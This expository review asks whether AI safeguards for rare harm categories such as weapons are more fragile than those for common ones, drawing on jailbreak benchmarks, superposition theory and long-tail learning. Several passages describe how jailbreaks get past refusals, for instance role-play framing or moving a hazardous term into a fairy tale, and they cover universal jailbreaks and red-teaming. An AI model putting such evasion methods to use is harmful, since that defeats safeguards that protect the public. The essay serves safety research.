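# Are Safeguards for Rare Harm Categories More Fragile Than Those for Common Ones?

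## What counts as rare, fragile and inherent

In AI safety, a safeguard is anything that stops an AI model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers on user inputs and model outputs, and sometimes remove hazardous text from the data before training. They also sort dangerous requests into harm categories, such as fraud, hate or indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Some categories come up constantly in a chatbot's traffic and others almost never. One worry is that safeguards are more fragile for rare categories than for common ones, because a model trained on few examples of a hazard represents it less well internally and so refuses less reliably.

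The rarest requests include some of the most dangerous. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, an engineering consortium's test of safeguards, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) took special care over what they published on indiscriminate weapons, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and hard to contain, and a lack of specialised knowledge holds attackers back. Language models can supply that knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A weakness confined to such a rare category would also be easy to miss. If one request in a million concerned weapons of this kind, a system that answered every one of them could still handle 99.9999% of its traffic properly.

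### How models learn, and how developers make them refuse

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment in a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. The model learns from this text rather than from facts or rules entered by hand, so it learns little about subjects the text barely covers. Post-training then prepares the model for use by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding desirable output.

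Refusal training is part of post-training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI does it. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category with a written policy that separates safe answers from unsafe ones. The developers first give a model the prompt and the policy, collect its reasoning and answers, and discard the unsafe answers. They then train on the rest with the policy text removed, so that the model learns to apply the policy without having it in the prompt. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and each one is scored. The older scheme based the score on whether the model had correctly refused. The newer one uses a product, *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how well it follows the policy, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation sets *s* to zero,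 so the reward is zero however helpful the answer was, while a borderline violation reduces the reward less.

Classifiers are separate programs that label text as harmful or harmless and can block it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that learns from synthetic conversations generated from a written list of rules, which allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. A developer who can generate training conversations can produce thousands of examples in a category that hardly anyone asks about.

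Data filtering acts earlier, on the training data. A developer might remove virology papers from the pretraining data so that the model never learns what is in them. Bengio and colleagues point out that this is hard to do well, partly because whether a passage is harmful depends on its context. Filtering also deliberately makes a hazard rare in the training data. A model trained on almost nothing about a pathogen may fail to recognise a dangerous request about it, but it may also be unable to give a useful answer. Most tests of safeguards reliably measure only whether the model fails to refuse, not whether its answer is dangerous.

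### Representations, directions, probes and steering

A network turns each word fragment in a text into a list of several thousand numbers and revises that list at every layer. Researchers call the list a hidden state, or the model's activations, and treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A model's representation of a concept is the pattern in these numbers that goes with it. Often the pattern is close to a direction in this space, and the further a hidden state lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

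Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, describe the simplest way to find a concept's direction, which is to average the hidden states for texts that contain the concept and subtract the average for texts that don't. To use the direction as a probe, researchers multiply a new hidden state by it, entry by entry, and add up the products. A high total indicates that the concept is present. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the direction to the hidden state while the model is running and see how the output changes. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), for instance, adding a direction computed from harmful and harmless instructions made models refuse innocent requests.

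A probe that detects a hazard well may not be useful for changing the model's behavior. Sadeghi and Becker explain that the difference between two groups' average activations ignores how widely the texts in each group scatter, while the best detector discounts the directions in which they scatter most, so the two can point different ways. A probe may therefore pick up a hazard in the activations even though the model's refusals don't use that signal. Estimating the scatter across thousands of dimensions also takes many examples, and researchers have few for rare harm categories. A probe for a rare category can therefore do badly because it had too little training data, even if nothing is wrong with the model.

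### Three kinds of rarity

"Rare" can mean at least three things. Text frequency is how often a concept appears in the pretraining text. Safety-training frequency is how many examples of a harm category appear in the data that developers use to teach refusal or to train a classifier. Request frequency is how often users of a deployed system send requests in that category.

Nuclear weapons are rare in some senses but not in others. The general concept is common in text, since histories, newspapers and novels are full of bombs, treaties and test sites. Engineering detail is rarer because governments keep much of it classified. Requests are also few, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes nuclear conversations with AI systems as "rare but high-stakes". Even so, the category has received a great deal of attention. Staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration spent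 a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a curated list of indicators that separate weapons development from nuclear energy, medicine and policy. Anthropic used the list to build a dedicated classifier. It checked the classifier with the agency on hundreds of synthetic prompts, because neither side could share its real data.

Nuclear weapons are thus a common topic in text, but the technical details are scarce there, users seldom raise the topic, and safety teams have covered it heavily. Strong safeguards in this category would be weak evidence against the hypothesis, because safety teams put exceptional effort into them. Even request frequency depends on what one counts. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons back into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Discussion of nuclear weapons can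 therefore surge without any increase in requests for help building them.

The mismatch can also run the other way. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of how language models handle harmful prompts, conjectures that safety-training data concentrates on publicly salient harms and thinly covers others, including abuse aimed at disabled people. Such abuse is presumably not scarce in web text, but if the conjecture is right, it is rare in safety-training data. The paper notes that this cannot be verified from the models' behaviour alone.

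Outsiders can rarely tell how common a harm category is. Developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and the figures they do release are easy to misread. Yuan and colleagues give the make-up of about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts that they used for evaluation: 67% "illicit", 14% hate, 10% sensitive information and 9% erotic. These are shares of a test sample, not of all traffic or the training data. The "illicit" group also combines biological and chemical weapons with cybercrime and ordinary wrongdoing, and a category can look common only because it is defined broadly.

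### Measures of fragility

Fragility needs the same unpacking. The baseline unsafe-response rate is the share of plainly worded harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. The attack success rate is the share of altered requests that do, where the alteration is a jailbreak: a rewording that is meant to get past the safeguards, for example by wrapping the request in a role-play. Maple and colleagues send each system the same request in both forms and define the resilience gap as the fall in the share of safe answers between the two conditions. Since they count every answer as either safe or unsafe, this comes to

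resilience gap = attack success rate − baseline unsafe-response rate.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of requests in category A when they are plainly worded and 18% under attack, while the rates for category B are 20% and 24%. B's safeguards fail more often in both conditions, but attacks raise A's rate by 16 points and B's by only 4. A is therefore more fragile if fragility means how much attacks raise the unsafe rate, but B is if it means how often safeguards fail. Both definitions are reasonable. Part of the difference between the two increases is arithmetic, because a category that starts with a higher unsafe rate has less room to get worse. An attack can even lower the rate if the model fails to decode disguised requests or refuses them because they look like jailbreaks.

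All of these rates depend on what counts as unsafe. Maple and colleagues give every answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives information that materially helps someone carry it out. In most categories a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe, so an answer can be unsafe for treating the act as acceptable even if it gives no useful information.

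Another measure is the number of hours an expert needs to break the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the time that a skilled attacker working for this government testing body needs to find a universal jailbreak. This is one method that works across a range of harmful requests and extracts answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's newer classifiers, reports a similar measure, the rate at which attackers discover vulnerabilities and the shortest time any of them took. Expert hours come closer than a benchmark to what a determined adversary would face, because a benchmark runs a fixed list of known attacks, whereas a person who fails can try something else. But they are noisy, since they depend on the attacker's skill and on whether some published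 trick happens to work that week. They also apply to the whole system, so they can't be used to tell whether the refusal training or a classifier stopped an attack, which one would want to know when testing a claim about a model's representations.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

A weakness is inherent to rarity if it remains when rare and common harm categories get equal effort and equal safety-training data. For example, a developer could take one category that is common in pretraining text and one that is scarce, write equally careful policies for both, supply the same number of safety-training examples, and spend the same number of hours attacking and repairing the safeguards for each. If the safeguards for the scarce category still break more easily, the weakness is inherent; otherwise, it was due to neglect. The amount of pretraining text has to stay unequal because that difference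 is what makes one category rare.

The scarce category could be inherently weaker by this definition and still catch up with ten times as many examples, in which case the remedy would be a larger budget for it. If no number of examples closed the difference, developers would have to rely on something other than refusal, such as an external classifier, though most such classifiers are themselves language models with their own pretraining history.

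The hypothesis is a chain of three claims:

1. Models represent rare concepts worse than common ones.
2. Worse representations give weaker refusals.
3. Weaker refusals fall more easily to attack.

In the first claim, "rare" means appearing infrequently in text. The mechanism usually proposed is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The claim could hold for obscure technical terms but not for the broad concept of a weapon that kills thousands, and a request usually contains both.

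The second claim therefore does not follow from the first. A model might need a precise representation of a particular nerve agent to refuse a request about it. Or it might only need to detect an intent to hurt people. In that case, one general representation of harm would work for every category, and safeguards for rare categories would rely on those for common ones. The frequency of a category in safety training also matters, since many examples might teach a model to refuse reliably even if its representation of the topic is poor.

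The third claim looks obvious and is the easiest to overrate. If a model only barely refuses a plain request, a weak attack should be enough to make it comply. But some attacks may disable refusal for every subject, in which case the strength of the representation behind any one category would hardly matter.

Request frequency can produce the same pattern, even though it is not part of the chain. Bengio and colleagues note that developers need specific examples of a failure in order to train against it. Users supply thousands of examples in categories they ask about often, but in a category nobody asks about, the developer has to pay someone to invent them and may not do so.

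That makes developer effort the first rival explanation. The UK AI Security Institute uses it mainly to explain why some AI systems are better defended than others, which it says usually depends on the effort and resources that companies put in. It gives two reasons for differences between harm categories: companies may build some safeguards, such as extra monitors, for a single category, and categories with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend. The first reason also depends on where a company directs its effort. The institute does not mention rarity in either case. Effort could make safeguards for a rare category weak through neglect or, as in the nuclear case, strong through exceptional care.

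Severity is the second, and it mostly hides any inherent weakness, because companies spend the most on the harms they fear most. It also affects how safety is measured. Maple and colleagues apply heightened scrutiny to child sexual exploitation and don't accept a fictional frame as an excuse, so an answer that would pass in another category can count as unsafe there.

The last rival explanation is overlap with harmless requests. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a question about the current and wiring needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away, which could come from someone planning a fireworks display or someone building a bomb. Most high-risk biology questions are ambiguous in the same way. Child sexual exploitation content, by contrast, has no lawful purpose, so a developer can forbid it outright without turning away legitimate users. Overlap produces much the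 same symptoms as poor representation, in that the dangerous request is close to harmless ones and the model refuses it inconsistently. But the cause would be that the requests really are alike, so even a model that represented both perfectly would face the same difficulty.

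## Theory: how rare features share space in a neural network

In theory, a shortage of space could lead models to represent rare concepts worse than common ones. Researchers call each property that a network represents, such as being written in French or mentioning a nerve agent, a feature. A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 feature directions at right angles to one another. A language model presumably represents many more features than that, so it has to let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory of superposition and includes vulnerability to attack among the phenomena that researchers have used it to explain. The important question for safeguards is whether the shortage of space mainly affects rare features.

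### The toy model

Much of the theory comes from a network small enough to understand completely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave this network lists of *n* numbers, each representing one feature. Each number is zero with probability *S*, which means the feature is absent. Otherwise the feature is active and takes a random value between 0 and 1. A feature that is zero on most inputs is called sparse.

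The network has to squeeze each list into *m* dimensions, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then recover the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of feature values, and *W* is a grid of weights with one column per feature. Each column is its feature's direction, and the hidden state *h* is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To read a feature back, the network uses the feature's direction as a probe on *h*. It then adds an adjustable constant *b*, called the bias, and applies the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

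Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the errors small. The quantity it minimises, the loss, is

*L* = Σ *Iᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)²

summed over features and inputs. The importance *Iᵢ* is a number that the experimenters choose for each feature. It stands for how useful the feature is, which in a real network would be how much recognising it improves the predictions.

When a network has two dimensions for five features of differing importance, the number it stores depends on how sparse the features are. If all five are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and ignores the other three. If each feature is absent from 80% of inputs, it stores four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

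### What it costs to leave a feature out

If the network ignores a feature and always outputs zero for it, the error on each input is the feature's whole value. The average cost is therefore

cost of leaving a feature out = importance × frequency × mean square value.

The mean square of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 is 1/3. Leaving out a feature with an importance of 1 therefore adds 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.033, to the loss if the feature is active in 10% of inputs. If it is active in 0.1% of inputs, leaving it out adds about 0.00033, a hundredth as much. (The network can do slightly better by using the bias to output an ignored feature's average value, but this only lowers the first figure to 0.031 and barely changes the second.) If two equally important features compete for the last free dimension, the network lowers its loss most by giving that dimension to the more common one.

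### Why rare features are cheap to pack together

Features can also share a dimension. Suppose the network has one hidden dimension and represents features A and B as opposite directions along it. When A appears alone with a value of 0.8, the hidden value is 0.8. A's readout is 0.8 and B's is −0.8, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the network recovers both correctly. It makes errors only when A and B appear together. If A is 0.8 and B is 0.5, the hidden value is 0.3, so the network recovers A as 0.3 and B as zero.

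Rare features can share space with little added loss because they are almost never active at the same time. If each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other, both are active with probability *p*². Averaged over the possible values, each such collision adds 1/3 to the loss, so collisions add *p*²/3 overall. Storing the second feature instead of ignoring it lowers the loss by *p*/3. Collisions therefore cancel a fraction *p* of that reduction, which is a tenth for features active in 10% of inputs and a thousandth for features active in 0.1%.

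*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls this kind of collision simultaneous interference. The other kind, alternating interference, occurs when one feature is present and the network has to detect that its neighbour is absent. The benefit of representing a feature is proportional to its frequency, so the paper argues that whether a network uses superposition depends mainly on how much collisions harm performance. That harm nearly disappears when features are rare enough and unrelated to each other.

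This requires the ReLU. Shi and colleagues explain that as two features sharing one dimension become sparser, a readout with a ReLU comes to recover nearly all the variation in both, while a purely linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each.

### What overlap does to a readout

Most overlapping directions are neither opposite nor identical. If every direction has length 1, the readout of feature *j*, before the bias and the ReLU, is

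readout of *j* = *aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ* cos(*i*, *j*)

where *aⱼ* is the feature's own strength and the sum runs over all the other active features. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use this formula to define interference, which is everything in the readout that comes from other features.

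If the directions for a rare hazard and a common harmless topic have a cosine of 0.3, about the overlap between neighbouring corners of the pentagon, the topic at full strength produces a hazard readout of 0.3 even when the hazard is absent. Three such topics together produce a readout of 0.9, nearly as high as if the hazard were present, which would cause a false alarm in a safeguard. Overlaps can also be negative. If the hazard is present at a strength of 0.5, along with two topics at full strength that each have a cosine of −0.3 with it, the readout is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The ReLU turns that into zero, so a safeguard would miss the hazard.

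A negative bias can suppress false readings. With a bias of −0.3, one harmless topic no longer triggers the hazard's readout. But a real instance of the hazard at full strength reads only 0.7, and any instance weaker than 0.3 reads zero. The network can make up for the loss at high strengths by lengthening the feature's direction, but it still misses the faintest instances.

### One rare feature among common ones

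Elhage and colleagues mostly varied sparsity for all features at once, so their main results compare networks whose features are all common with networks whose features are all rare. The hypothesis about safeguards concerns a rare feature among common ones, and the loss formula gives a different result for that case. The table shows the formula's results for a feature and a neighbour with a cosine of 0.3, both with an importance of 1, before any correction by the bias.

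| Feature and neighbour | Cost of leaving the feature out | Cost of false readings of it | Share of its appearances that coincide with the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both active in 10% of inputs | 0.033 | 0.0027 | 10% |
| Both active in 0.1% | 0.00033 | 0.00003 | 0.1% |
| Feature in 0.1%, neighbour in 10% | 0.00033 | 0.0030 | 10% |

When two overlapping features are equally frequent, false readings cause less than a tenth as much error as leaving one feature out. When a rare feature overlaps with a common one, false readings of the rare feature cause nine times as much error as leaving it out, because the common feature often activates the rare one's readout. The network can drop the rare feature, move it away from the common ones or suppress the false readings with a bias. A bias of −0.3 would cause about a fifth as much error as dropping the feature. If language models work this way,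 a model might still detect a rare hazard when a request mentions it explicitly but miss it when the request only implies it.

In one small experiment, Elhage and colleagues varied how often a single feature was active. They started with five equally important features in two dimensions, each active in 5% of inputs, which the network arranged as a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more frequent, the others moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, or active in roughly 2% of inputs, the best solution changed abruptly. The four common features formed two opposite pairs, which cause each other no false readings, and the network stopped representing the rare one.

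This result is the closest the 2022 work comes to testing the hypothesis, and it supports the hypothesis because a modest difference in frequency was enough to remove a feature. But a network with thousands of dimensions has many more ways to rearrange its features than one with two dimensions and five features. Training also often got stuck in a worse arrangement, so the researchers had to train each network several times and keep the best result. A later toy transformer with one underrepresented feature is a somewhat more realistic test.

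### Importance can offset rarity

High importance can make up for low frequency, because the loss from leaving out a feature depends on its frequency multiplied by its importance. Leaving out a feature that is active in 0.1% of inputs and has an importance of 100 adds as much loss as leaving out one that is active in 10% and has an importance of 1. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, along with the sparsity of both features. Depending on the combination, the network left out the second feature, represented both in opposite directions, or used the whole dimension for the second, with sudden changes between these outcomes.

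*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats the same problem as one of dividing limited capacity among features. A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension that it effectively has to itself. This is 1 if the feature has its own dimension, 1/2 if it shares one with a feature pointing in the opposite direction, and 0 if the network does not represent it. For a network with three neurons and six features, the paper maps how one feature's capacity changes with its relative importance and with sparsity.

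Safety training might raise the importance of a rare hazard in this sense, though this is an inference, since none of these toy models has a separate safety-training stage. It is plausible because developers can penalise a bad answer about a rare weapon as heavily as they like. In OpenAI's scheme, for example, a severe violation reduces the reward to zero however rare the topic is. Developers can also make the topic more frequent by writing more training examples about it. In the toy model, greater importance increases both the benefit of storing a feature and the penalty for misreading it, so training favours giving that feature a cleaner direction and leaving less important features with less clean ones.

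This may not work so neatly, because importance shapes the directions from the start of training in the toy model, whereas refusal training comes after pretraining has already arranged them. If large networks get stuck in one arrangement as easily as the small ones did, safety training might strengthen the response to a blurred feature without making the feature clearer. The model would then refuse more requests about the hazard, but also more harmless requests that resemble them.

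### Weak and strong superposition

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, changed the toy model so that features in the same network differ in frequency. In most of their experiments, frequency falls off with rank, as it does for words, so a few features are very common and most are rare. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks the weights and that they could also reverse.

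In weak superposition, the network stores the most frequent features almost without overlap and drops the rest. The loss is then the mean square value times the summed frequency of the dropped features. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank and the network keeps the 100 most frequent of 1,000 features, the 900 it drops still account for 31% of all appearances.

In strong superposition, the network keeps every feature, but the frequent ones have longer directions, and the typical overlap between them is close to 1/√*m*, about the smallest the geometry allows. Only about *m*²/2 features can be spread out this well. The less frequent ones have shorter directions and larger overlaps, in some networks close to 1, and some of these overlaps hardly shrank as the network grew. Liu and colleagues picture the rare features as squeezed into a narrow region where they overlap heavily with each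 other but little with the common ones. This fits the arithmetic in the table, where overlap between two rare features adds much less error than overlap between a rare feature and a common one.

Whether superposition in a language model is weak or strong affects the hypothesis. Under weak superposition, the model might have no representation of an obscure hazard, while under strong superposition it would have one but might confuse the hazard with some other obscure thing. That confusion would do little harm if both were poisons, but if the other were a harmless industrial chemical, the model might refuse requests about both or neither.

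Liu and colleagues found signs of strong superposition in four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or word fragment) as a feature and examined the vectors that the models use to choose the next token. Although there were far more tokens than dimensions, every token had a vector clearly different from zero, so the models had not dropped the rare ones. The average squared overlap between vectors was roughly 1/*m*, as in the toy model.

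These numbers are fairly reassuring. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens. The typical overlap at that width would be about 0.016, a twentieth of the 0.3 in the worked example, and *m*²/2 is about 8.4 million, so the whole vocabulary could in principle be well spread out. But the measurements on real models are averages over the vocabulary, and an average can hide large overlaps among the rarest tokens. Tokens are also a poor substitute for concepts, because nobody knows how many concepts a language model represents, and many hazards have names made up of several common word fragments.

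### Word frequency and context

The features in these models mostly appear independently of each other, unlike words in real text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on real word statistics. They removed function words from a collection of Wikipedia articles, took the 10,000 most frequent remaining words, and represented each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs as a list of ones and zeros showing which of these words it contained.

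In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, meaning that a linear readout recovered at least about half of the variation in each. Another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition, where the network recovered that much only by using the ReLU to filter out interference. The remaining 5,405 words fell into neither group, presumably in most cases because the network reconstructed them too poorly. With realistic frequencies, then, the most common words got the representations that are easiest to read.

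Interference sometimes helped this network, because related words improved each other's reconstruction. "Beatles" is too rare to have a nearly independent direction, and the network barely reconstructed it when it was the only word in the input. The network did much better in ordinary passages, because the words that usually accompany "Beatles" contributed to its readout. Other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles". Similarly, "December" improved the reconstruction of "Christmas". Other weather terms improved the reconstruction of "mbar", a unit of air pressure, in every test passage containing it, but the network could not reconstruct "mbar" in an unusual context.

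A model might rely on the usual technical context of a rare hazardous term to recognise it in the same way. A jailbreak that moved the term into a fairy tale would then remove much of that context. This is speculation, because Prieto and colleagues did not study harmful requests, but it would explain how a model could refuse a plain question about a rare hazard and still answer a disguised one.

However, they also found that even words the network reconstructed badly ended up near related words, with medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology forming separate groups within a larger science cluster. A model might therefore be unable to tell two obscure toxins apart but still place both among poisons, which could be enough for it to refuse.

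Features that always occur together can also merge. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks gave such features separate dimensions when there was room and placed them side by side when there was not. When there was very little room, the network stored only their combination, which lost the distinction between them. In an experiment with three pairs, merging affected common features rather than rare ones. All three pairs had merged when the features were active in at least a quarter of inputs, and none merged at about 5% or below.

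### Superposition and attacks

An attacker can exploit overlap between features even when it does no harm on ordinary inputs. Few features are active on any one ordinary input, so false readings usually stay small. But an attacker can alter an input to change many features slightly, choosing each change so that all the interference pushes the same readout in the same direction. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

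In their 2022 toy model, Elhage and colleagues allowed changes to an input of up to a tenth of the average input's size. As superposition developed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes as a network without superposition, and vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to conclude that superposition causes adversarial examples in practice, because there are other good explanations.

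Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether changing superposition changes a network's vulnerability to attack, and whether changing vulnerability changes superposition. They first trained 30 networks, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions, at different levels of sparsity. Sparser features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, except for a marked dip when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition. They then trained networks of the same size on adversarial examples, which reduced superposition. Ordinary networks had about twice as much interference, on average, as these adversarially trained ones. They could test only the second direction in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, where adversarially trained versions appeared to have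 less superposition by an indirect measure.

Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between class directions in toy classifiers to predict the most effective way to push an input from one class to another. A standard search method found attacks that closely matched these predictions, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. When they forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not affect that class's inputs.

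The pattern also appeared in vision transformers, image classifiers with the same kind of architecture as language models. For example, an attack that made the classifier mistake a truck for a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship", though the attack targeted neither class. Overlaps between the class directions predicted such side effects well when the network had to represent ten classes in two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly when it had ten dimensions (0.16). Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change, and in a network with enough dimensions that may be a weakness other than superposition.

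*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examines why training against attacks reduces superposition, using a toy model with 100 equally frequent features, 30 with large values and 70 with small ones. Networks trained on adversarial examples dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. At the two highest levels, ordinary training had kept every feature. The weak features' values were 30 times smaller, so leaving one out adds 900 times less to the network's loss. Leaving out a rare feature also adds little to the loss, so training a model to resist attacks might remove rare features too. Elimadi did not test this, because the study never varied the frequency of individual features.

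The relationship between robustness and superposition may not be consistent. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used their own measure to estimate how many features image classifiers represent. Adversarial training reduced the number when the task was hard or the network small. When the task was easy and the network had capacity to spare, adversarial training increased it while making the network more robust. Bereska and colleagues say this contradicts the simple idea that superposition causes vulnerability. Their measure differs from the one Gorton and Lewis used for ResNet18, which may explain part of the disagreement.

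None of these attack experiments compared rare features with common ones in the same network. The toy models used equally frequent features, and the image datasets have roughly equal numbers of pictures per class. These studies therefore did not test whether rarity makes a feature easier to attack. That is a reasonable inference from two separate results: rare features overlap more in the toy model of Liu and colleagues, and attacks exploit overlap in the networks that Stevinson and colleagues studied.

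### From toy features to refusals

The toy networks have to return the value of every feature, while a language model only has to decide whether to refuse. If common features such as an intention to hurt someone are enough for that decision, the model could refuse a request about an obscure poison even if it did not represent the poison's name. The name matters most when nothing else in the request looks dangerous, for example when someone asks in neutral technical language how to prepare a substance that only specialists would recognise as a weapon.

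Refusing a request takes computation as well as storage, because the model has to combine what it recognises about the topic, the purpose and the level of detail. Shi and colleagues describe results showing that, for certain families of simple logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than to store them. A network could therefore be wide enough to represent a rare hazard but not wide enough to work out reliably whether a request about it is acceptable. The basic toy model doesn't capture this computation, since it has only one hidden layer and does nothing with its features except return them.

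The attacks also differ. In the toy models, the attacker can change every feature by any small amount, whereas someone writing a jailbreak can only choose words, each of which changes many features at once.

The theory is hard to test on a language model mainly because researchers don't know what the model's features are. In the toy model, they choose the features themselves and can calculate every overlap exactly. In a real model, they have to estimate features from the activations, and, as Shi and colleagues point out, the network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well in words. To show that a model fails to distinguish a nerve agent from a pesticide when it refuses requests, researchers would therefore have to change the representation and see whether the refusals changed with it, because a large overlap between the two estimated directions would not be enough evidence.

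## Evidence from machine learning on rare classes and subgroups

Rarity is easier to study in image classifiers than in language models, because researchers know which class every picture belongs to and can make a class rare by removing most of its pictures. Networks trained on long-tailed datasets, which have a few large classes and many small ones, do worse on the small classes, both on ordinary images and on images altered to fool them. This is strong evidence that rarity itself can cause fragility, but it may not carry over to refusals, because the correct response is the same for every harm category.

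### Memorising rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, set out to explain why networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, even the outliers and mislabelled examples, still do well on new data. The explanation treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few of these subpopulations are common and most are rare, and a model often can't classify one reliably until it has seen at least one example of it.

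In a training set of *n* examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. Some are so rare that they will hardly ever come up again, so learning their labels barely improves accuracy. Others make up about 1/*n* of all the data, and learning the label of one of these lowers the error rate by roughly 1/*n*. A single example isn't enough to tell the two kinds apart, so the model has to fit all the single examples to benefit from the useful ones. Long-tailed data contains enough useful ones to make a meaningful difference to the error rate.

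Feldman counts a label as memorised if the model gets it right only because the example was in the training set:

memorisation = P(correct, trained with the example) − P(correct, trained without it)

The main theorem gives the cost of not fitting these examples:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + *τ* × (expected number of single examples not fitted)

Here *τ* depends only on *n* and on how frequencies are distributed. Suppose 50,000 training examples are drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, each with a frequency inversely proportional to its rank. Then *τ* is about 0.47/*n*, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. A model that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum. With ten equally common classes, the optimum would be about 15%.

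Methods that limit memorisation, such as compressing a model or training it with strong privacy guarantees, should therefore reduce accuracy most on rare subgroups. But the theorem applies only where the rest of the data isn't enough to predict an example's label, and this condition may not hold for refusals.

Later work supports Feldman's theory but suggests limits to it. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, counts that study and earlier image experiments as confirmation, but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of them. *Random Label Prediction Heads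 for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measured memorisation by how well a network could reproduce random labels attached to its training images. This measure did not correlate with Feldman's, so a network that memorises more in general does not necessarily do better on rare examples.

### When rare classes merge

The last layer of a classifier has one vector for each class, and the network predicts the class whose vector best matches the activations. If all classes have the same number of training examples, long training spreads these vectors as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the cosine between any two vectors is −1/9.

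Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, analyzed training data in which each common class has *R* times as many examples as each rare class. As *R* grows, the vectors for the rare classes move closer together, and above some finite value of *R* they become identical. For any given input, the network then gives every rare class the same probability. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse. It happens because the common classes dominate the loss while weight decay limits the total length of the vectors, so training uses that length to separate the common classes.

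They derived this from a simplified model that treats the activations as freely adjustable numbers, then confirmed it in real networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing). Complete collapse could require extreme imbalance. In one network with seven common classes and three rare ones, the rare classes' vectors merged at *R* = 5,000 on CIFAR-10, with one picture per rare class, and at *R* = 3,000 on FashionMNIST, with two.

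Accuracy on the rare classes can be very poor before that point. With 6,000 training pictures in each common FashionMNIST class and six in each rare one, test accuracy on the rare classes ranged from 5.5% to 34.3%, depending on the network and the number of common classes. Some results were below the 10% expected from random guessing because the networks misclassified many rare items as common ones. Fang and colleagues also trained networks on six pictures of every class, and these did better on the classes that had been rare. Since the number of pictures of those classes was the same, their rarity relative to the other classes must have caused some of the errors in the first experiment.

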